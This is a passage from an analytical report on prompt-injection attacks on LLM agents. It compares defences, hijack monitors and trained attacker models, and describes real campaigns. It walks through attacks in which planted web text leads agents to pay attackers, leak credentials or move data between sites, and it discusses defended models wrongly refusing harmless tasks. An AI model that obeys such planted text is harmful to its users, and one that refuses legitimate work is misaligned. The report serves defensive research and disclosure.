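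Meta SecAlign ran out of steps only one percentage point more often than the undefended Llama-3-8B, although it is based on the newer Llama 3.1. In a separate run, Li and Zhao marked tool results as untrusted, as Meta intends, and the model finished 89.7% of tasks without a single refusal. With the same marking, it had wrongly refused 3.6% of harmless single prompts, a rate that would lead to a refusal in about one in six five-step tasks if it applied to each step. Error rates measured on single prompts can therefore be a poor guide to error rates in an agent's run.

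Li and Zhao also conclude that defence training makes models both less secure and more likely to refuse harmless requests. They tested this on 350 hand-picked prompts, of which 289 were attacks and 61 were harmless. They chose 160 of the attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied, and the harmless prompts because defended models had refused them. So StruQ's false refusal rate of 71% on the harmless prompts shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

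### Whether OpenAI measured the same thing

OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 had kept its normal capabilities but gave no figures. This claim is compatible with the results in *The Autonomy Tax*, because the models and the training were so different. StruQ and SecAlign, as He and colleagues explain, teach a model to imitate or prefer correct responses. Adversarial training with RL instead rewards the model for finishing the user's task despite the attack.

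Li and Zhao give an example from SecAlign's training in which the user asks for the contents of a file that includes an injection. The preferred response is a refusal and a warning, so the model learns to prefer an answer that doesn't fulfil the request. OpenAI's reward, by contrast, favoured completing the request. Wallace and colleagues also included GPT-Red's attacks in a training run that covered a wide range of ordinary tasks, which should have made a general loss of ability less likely.

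Li and Zhao counted agents that could not finish short tasks within ten steps. OpenAI says it tested general capabilities and used its own tasks to check for excessive refusals, but its announcement does not give the length of any of these tasks. A model that wrongly stopped once in 200 steps could look almost perfect on single requests and still interrupt 22% of fifty-step tasks. A better test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the attacks and one without, on long tasks that include harmless instructions from third parties.

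### Ten defences on open-ended tasks

AgentDyn comes closer to such a test, because its tasks require the agent to change its plan and follow some helpful third-party instructions. Li and colleagues used it to compare ten defences. The comparison is independent for most of them, but three of the paper's six authors also worked on PIGuard and DRIFT. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, except for the last two rows, which compare Meta SecAlign with the Llama model it is based on.

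| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
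| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| None (Llama-3.3-70B) | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting kept the agent useful but stopped few attacks. ProtectAI and PIGuard stopped nearly all attacks, but they also blocked nearly all the agent's work because they could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard2 interfered little with the agent's work when there was no attack. During attacks, it discarded whole tool results, including information the agent needed, and still let 27.2% of attacks succeed.

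An example from AgentDyn's banking tools shows why the other defences had trouble. When a payment exceeds $500, the bank emails a one-time code that the agent has to find and enter. The user asked only for a payment, so a plan made at the start may not include opening the mailbox. Tool Filter chooses the agent's tools before work begins and often leaves out one the agent needs later. CaMeL follows a fixed program. DRIFT also starts with a plan, but a second component can approve departures from it, which probably explains why DRIFT completed more tasks.

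Progent can change the agent's permissions during a task, but it often chose the wrong ones when there were many tools. According to Li and colleagues, these mistakes accumulated until Progent had blocked almost every useful tool, so they did more harm in longer tasks.

CaMeL's zeros reflect its setup more than its security. *AutoDojo* leaves CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each group of tasks. CaMeL lowered completion by far less, 21.6 percentage points, on the professional tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues used. Li and colleagues also told every agent to work without asking the user for confirmation. That instruction kept undefended agents from stalling, but it ruled out referring doubtful steps to a person.

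Meta SecAlign 70B had the best balance of usefulness and security. In tests without attacks, it completed 55% of tasks, compared with 10% for the undefended Llama model. Resistance to injections can't explain a gain that large, and the two models may have differed in how well they called tools. The reduction in attack success from 11.9% to 9.0% probably understates the improvement in resistance, because a more capable agent is better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. The 8-billion-parameter version completed only 5% of AgentDyn's tasks, although it had finished 85.6% of the AgentDojo tasks in *The Autonomy Tax*. AgentDyn's harder tasks account for some of that gap, and a looser definition of completion in that paper may account for more.

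With newer models, the system-level defences seemed to add little security relative to how much they reduced task completion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of tasks without a defence, and the standard attack succeeded 0.9% of the time. DRIFT reduced the attack success rate to 0.2%, but it reduced completion to 28.3%. With GPT-5.1, DRIFT reduced completion from 61.7% to 1.7%. Li and colleagues also wrote attacks for particular scenarios, and these attacks succeeded 2.1% to 5.6% of the time against three newer models without defences.

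Those attack success rates are too low to represent a trained attacker. On the same test suite, Yin and colleagues' attacker hijacked GPT-5.6-Luna in 69.6% of single attempts. The completion rates are more reliable evidence because they come from tests without attacks, which do not depend on an attacker's skill.

Even undefended agents fail more often as tasks get longer. Under attack, GPT-4o completed every two-step task but only 23.6% of those that took more than ten steps. A defence that adds steps through refusals and retries would push more tasks past ten steps.

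### Recognising a hijack partway through

A monitor could reduce these drawbacks by leaving the agent alone until something looks wrong. To develop and test one, researchers need runs that show exactly where each hijack begins. AgentDrift, a collection by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, has 12,536 synthetic runs. It labels each of their 71,024 steps as harmless, hijacked, the arrival of an injection, or the arrival of an injection that the agent resisted. The collection also includes 1,500 harmless runs that look suspicious, such as one in which a colleague asks for a document to be sent to the company's own audit address.

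In full and partial hijacks, which make up 84% of hijacked runs, the agent serves the attacker in the step right after it reads the injection. To prevent that first harmful action, a monitor must raise the alarm after the tool result arrives and before the agent responds to it. In delayed hijacks, the agent takes at least one ordinary step first. A later alarm can still limit the damage, since the average hijacked run has 2.2 hijacked steps.

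Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a simple classifier on finished runs. It caught 55.4% of the hijacks and wrongly flagged 10.5% of ordinary runs, 11.6% of the suspicious-looking ones and 18.7% of those in which the agent had resisted an attack. They did not measure how early a detector could recognise a hijack.

False alarms become a bigger problem when attacks are rare. About 44% of the test runs were hijacked, and 78% of the classifier's alarms were correct. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, then in 100,000 sessions the classifier would catch about 55 of the 100 hijacks and raise about 10,500 false alarms. An analyst would have to check roughly 190 alarms for each real hijack the classifier caught.

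*DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector that uses the order of the steps. The detector does much better than the simple classifier on partial and delayed hijacks and raises fewer false alarms, 14 in the whole test set. But it gave 12 of those 14 runs a probability of hijacking above 99%, so a stricter threshold would remove few false alarms. Six came from coding, where routine clean-up commands can look like the aftermath of a break-in, and six came from web browsing, where agents regularly visit unfamiliar sites.

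A language model may be even more likely to classify harmless work as malicious. The model that generated AgentDrift's runs also reviewed them, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless runs that looked suspicious, typically on the grounds that they should have been labelled malicious.

AgentDrift's runs have only 3 to 11 steps, and the injection nearly always arrives at the second or third. In four of the five subject areas, most of the fictional users appear only in hijacked runs or only in runs that were not hijacked, so looking up the user's details could be enough to classify 86.1% of test runs correctly. Pinjari and Saint-Germain advise anyone using the collection to hide these details or to make sure that no user appears in both training and testing.

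*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that detectors that read a model's internal activations could pass the usual tests by tracking how far a conversation had progressed and how much text the agent had just read. In a long task, such a detector might raise an alarm just because the agent had been working for a while. The paper recommends comparing each attacked run with a clean run of the same task, and reporting how many successful attacks a monitor stops at a fixed rate of false alarms.

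*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about timing. It studies an attack that splits harmful content into fragments, which a group of agents stores in memory and assembles only after the run ends. At its most sensitive setting, a classifier flagged 99.1% of unsafe runs, typically six steps after the first fragment arrived. When it was trained on unfinished runs, the first alarm moved to the opening step, with a median of twelve steps left. An alarm that early may be a guess, since there is nothing to detect before the first fragment arrives. With false alarms limited to 1% of clean runs, the detector still flagged 99.5% of attacks.

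That detector had an unusual amount of time because the harm came only at the end. It would have much less time against an injection that makes the agent send a file in its next step. Detecting a hijack afterwards can still help a company cancel a payment or change a password. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies this kind of audit, so it counts the hijacked sessions found afterwards rather than the actions prevented.

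### Choosing where to accept the cost

Whether a system-level limit is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur and how well they work. If 1% of tasks contained an attack, AgentDyn's figures imply that GPT-4o would lose about 63 completed tasks for each hijack DRIFT prevented. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which already resisted nearly all the standard attacks, would lose about 6,400. If a trained attacker could hijack Claude Sonnet 4.5 70% of the time, and DRIFT still blocked nearly every attempt, that number would fall to about 62. Losing 60 email summaries may be too much to prevent one misleading reply, but worthwhile to prevent the theft of a company's customer list.

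For open-ended work, these results favour trained resistance over a plan fixed in advance. Meta SecAlign 70B was trained to resist injections and can still do such work, while the system-level defences in AgentDyn reduced the number of completed tasks by at least a third with most models. The case for training is weaker against trained attackers, which have broken models that looked safe in tests with fixed attacks. When a job follows the same procedure every time, as many refunds do, developers can write the plan and its exceptions beforehand, so a fixed plan protects the agent with less loss of completed tasks.

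Developers can also apply strict limits to only a few actions. If a fifty-step task includes three payments or outgoing messages, a check that wrongly stops 1% of those actions interrupts 3% of tasks, compared with 39% if it checked every step. A rule that the payee must come from company records still works when the agent has to open an unexpected email to find a passcode. The other 47 steps would depend on the model's own resistance, so an attacker might still corrupt a summary or waste the agent's time. But the attacker could not redirect the payment without getting past the rule.

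## Who could mount such attacks outside a laboratory

Training an attacker model requires a target to practise on, a way to tell when an attack has worked, and enough money for thousands of attempts. OpenAI has all of these for its own models. University teams have trained attackers with much less, and their work is the best guide to what a criminal group could do.

| Resource | OpenAI | University teams | Outsider attacking a commercial agent |
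|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | Runs its own models | Pay for public interfaces or run open models | Pays for an account, which the provider could close |
| Practice setting | Simulations of its own products | Public test suites | The product itself |
| Success signal | Checks built into each task | Checks built into each test suite | Clear in the attacker's own account, often hidden in a victim's |
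| Computing power | Comparable to some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its initial training | Enough to train a model with 1.5 or 4 billion parameters | Depends on the attacker's budget |
| Target's reasoning | Full access | None in the black-box methods | None, unless the product leaks it |

### What the attempts cost

The clearest published figures come from Yin and colleagues, who report that PISmith queried its target about 15,000 times in training and about 32,000 times in all, and that RL-Hammer needed about 1.5 times as many queries. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, which anyone can download, so an attacker could practise on it without any provider noticing.

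Each of those queries produced a single reply. Training against an agent costs more because each attempt is a full run of the agent. Tasks in AgentDyn average about seven steps, so 15,000 attempts would take over 100,000 model calls. For a hundred-step hijack, the same number of attempts could take 1.5 million calls. Someone who can afford to train an attacker model to cause a single false payment may not be able to afford to train one that controls a long workflow.

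AutoInject makes up to 260 attempts at each pairing of a user task and an attacker goal, or as many as 247,000 across the 949 pairings in its main tests. Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet only on banking tasks because of the cost. But a criminal with one goal and one kind of victim would need to pay for only one pairing, and an individual could afford 260 attempts.

Cost also limited the strongest university attacker, a model with 4 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues trained it through public interfaces but could not afford to train it against GPT-5.6-Sol. A criminal group that expected to profit might spend more, and it could spread the cost over several targets, because the attacker also works on models it was not trained against.

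### Practising on the real product

Chen and colleagues object that RL-Hammer assumes too much access, since attackers can rarely experiment on the system they want to break. The objection is strong for a company's private agent, because few outsiders would have a simulation like the one GPT-Red used for the vending machine.

The objection is weaker for a consumer product. An attacker can open an account, put an injection in their own mailbox and watch what the agent does. They see every action and whether the agent also finished the user's task. Chen and colleagues consider the latter the hardest signal for an outsider to get. When attacking a real victim, the attacker sees only what reaches them, such as a payment or a stolen document.

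An outsider has to guess what the victim will ask the agent to do, whereas the university attacker models received the user's exact request. But a criminal can make the request predictable by, for example, publishing a fake help page for a particular piece of software, which will mostly attract agents whose users want help with that software.

OpenAI considers access to its models' reasoning an advantage over outsiders, but outsiders may be able to see the reasoning of other companies' agents. In *AgenticBlabbering*, the security company Guardio intercepted traffic between Perplexity's Comet browser and Perplexity's servers. The traffic contained the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and its uncertainty about the pages it visited.

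The Hacker News (2026) reported the demonstration in March. A user asked Comet to log in to a pet shop's website and submit a refund form, but the site was fake. Comet rejected the first version, which Guardio had deliberately made crude. An AI agent then read Comet's objections and rewrote the page to address them. Comet accepted the fourth version, logged in and handed over the user's details. The process took less than four minutes.

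Guardio's method was closer to search than to RL because it left the model's weights unchanged, although Guardio says it trained the scam. The attack was also phishing rather than prompt injection, since Comet was trying to do what the user had asked. The attack controlled only a login and a form.

Guardio argues that a scam refined against one agent will work on everyone who uses that agent. Its test doesn't establish this, because it used the same user request in every round. Other users would phrase the request differently, and Perplexity could update the agent. The test does show that an outsider who can see the target's reasoning can sometimes succeed within a few attempts, without training a model.

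Guardio recommends that agents stop without explaining why. This would deprive attackers of useful feedback, but users would also lose an explanation they might need.

### Attacks on commercial browsers

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examines how much damage a hijacked browser agent could do. The University of Washington researchers tested Brave, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Comet in January and February 2026. Ordinary browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which prevents one website from reading or changing another's content, but an agent that can read both sites may carry information between them.

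Four of the agents (Atlas in agent mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet) read content that a page had embedded from a different site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used this to build a working data-theft attack on Atlas. When the user asked for a summary of a page, planted text led the agent to enter the summary into a form that sent it, along with content from the other site, to the attacker. They wrote the attack by hand, and it required the agent to take only one action beyond summarizing the page.

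Their simple injections failed against the other three agents. They did not try to develop better ones, so a trained attacker might still succeed. If one did, the same-origin policy would offer little protection, because these browsers rely on the model to refuse. Claude for Chrome could also run code inside other websites, which would give a successful attacker more power.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, a 2026 benchmark, tests stronger injections of this kind. An attacker model rewrites the planted text over several rounds to make the agent move data between sites. The benchmark uses search and does not train the attacker with RL.

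Roesner and Kohlbrenner also describe a risk that requires no injection and persists through the agent's memory. Comet answered one question with facts it remembered from several earlier pages. If one of those pages had impersonated the user's bank, Comet might later have given the user a false phone number for it.

Firefox was the safest browser in the study and also the most limited. Its AI mode received only the text of the main page and could not act on websites, according to the paper. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call for limits built into the browser's design and recommend that people avoid AI browsers in the meantime. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the work.

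*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX later demonstrated a theft that worked on six AI browsers and plugins, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension. LayerX built a web page with a game that rewarded wrong answers. After playing it, the agents treated their usual rules as suspended. They followed a link to the user's code repository, copied login credentials and sent them to the attacker. The researchers designed the attack themselves, and it took a handful of steps. The stolen file was a harmless test file, but none of the agents recognized the theft as a violation of their rules.

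Some attacks on agents do not involve planted text. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Manifold Security had found a way for another browser extension to start Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks by faking a user's click. The agent could then read the user's email, documents and calendar. The user would first have to install the malicious extension. Training Claude to resist injections would not fix this, because Claude for Chrome's ordinary code failed to check whether the click was real. Attackers can choose whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, and it may not be in the model.

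### Planted text on the open web

Criminals have already started planting instructions for agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, covered by Mascellino (2026), describes two campaigns on live websites. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reports web-based injections observed outside the laboratory.

In the first campaign, the attacker tried to get agents to take a single action, paying $3 for a licence. A fake documentation page for a Python package contained instructions, hidden from human readers, to buy the licence to fix an error. The attacker also manipulated search results so that people and agents looking for the package would find the page. Ten code repositories linked to similar sites.

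Zscaler tested the page on its own agent, using 26 models in an isolated environment with no real money. Two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the payment. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the most vulnerable model in the human competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Zscaler had given the agent a payment tool with no spending limit. A product that asked the user before paying would have offered more protection.

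The second campaign used a fake site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for models to treat it as the official one. The attackers sought only that one false judgement. No model was fooled when Zscaler also supplied the real site. When it did not, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another.

These results come from Zscaler's own tests, although it describes them as "measurable real-world impact". It did not confirm that any victim's agent had paid. The first attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. The page also tried to charge human developers.

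Zscaler did not identify who wrote the planted text or whether they used a model. At least one injection followed a common pattern that takes no special training to write. A fixed text that works on a few models may be enough for a criminal who can reach many agents cheaply, especially when each theft is worth only $3. Training an attacker model would make more sense if the easy targets disappeared or each theft were worth more.

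None of these reports describes a criminal using an attacker model trained with RL. That is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because investigators usually find only the finished injection and cannot see how it was produced. A criminal could train an attacker model on private hardware and publish only the injections that worked. Still, the attacks that security companies have documented are much shorter than the workflows OpenAI describes.

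### Whether to publish the attackers

Yin and colleagues acknowledge in the PISmith paper that criminals could misuse their attacker model, but argue that researchers must find and disclose weaknesses before anyone can fix them. They therefore published their code and documented it as a research tool. They also asked others to use it only in controlled settings, though this request will not stop a criminal.

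Their later work on newer models, which also has public code, shows that defenders can benefit from such attacks. Yin and colleagues argue that weak tests create a false sense of security. The later attacker exposed weaknesses in SecOPD and GPT-5.6-Terra that the developers' published figures did not reveal. Without independent attackers, customers would have had to rely much more on the developers' own tests.

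OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it releases. In its announcement, OpenAI says this keeps the malicious abilities it trained into GPT-Red away from attackers, while its products still benefit from the resulting training. The company has published results and examples but, as Yin and colleagues point out, not the model or the details of its training recipe.

This secrecy makes OpenAI's claims harder to check. Outsiders cannot run GPT-Red against another company's model or test whether GPT-5.6 resists a version of GPT-Red trained differently. Chen and colleagues' comparison was similarly less certain because they had to reconstruct search code that Nasr and colleagues had not published.

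The risk also depends on what researchers release. Someone who has only the code must still pay for queries, build a practice setting and find the first successful attacks, but a trained attacker's weights would let them skip most of that work. Since trained attackers can transfer to new models, the weights could still be used against other models after one target is fixed. Publishing the code while restricting the weights to trusted testers would preserve much of the scientific benefit, though a capable criminal group could still repeat the training.

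Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the browser companies more than 60 days' notice before publishing the flaws they found. Brave, Google and Microsoft replied thoughtfully. According to the University of Washington, Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, and OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report. OpenAI said the researchers lacked a full end-to-end injection attack, although their paper describes a theft that worked in Atlas.

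LayerX says that after it reported its credential-theft attack, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's attempted fix failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. If companies act only when researchers present a complete attack, researchers have a reason to build more dangerous demonstrations.

Private notice also works less well for a weakness shared by many models. A browser company can often repair one faulty check within 60 days, but making a model more resistant may require new training, and every developer with a vulnerable model would have to do it. The PISmith ethics statement describes its approach as responsible disclosure and mentions reporting the findings to the research community, but not warning vendors first. OpenAI can retrain its own agent before describing an attack, as it did with Atlas, but a university team that finds the same weakness in six companies' models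 can't retrain them before publishing.
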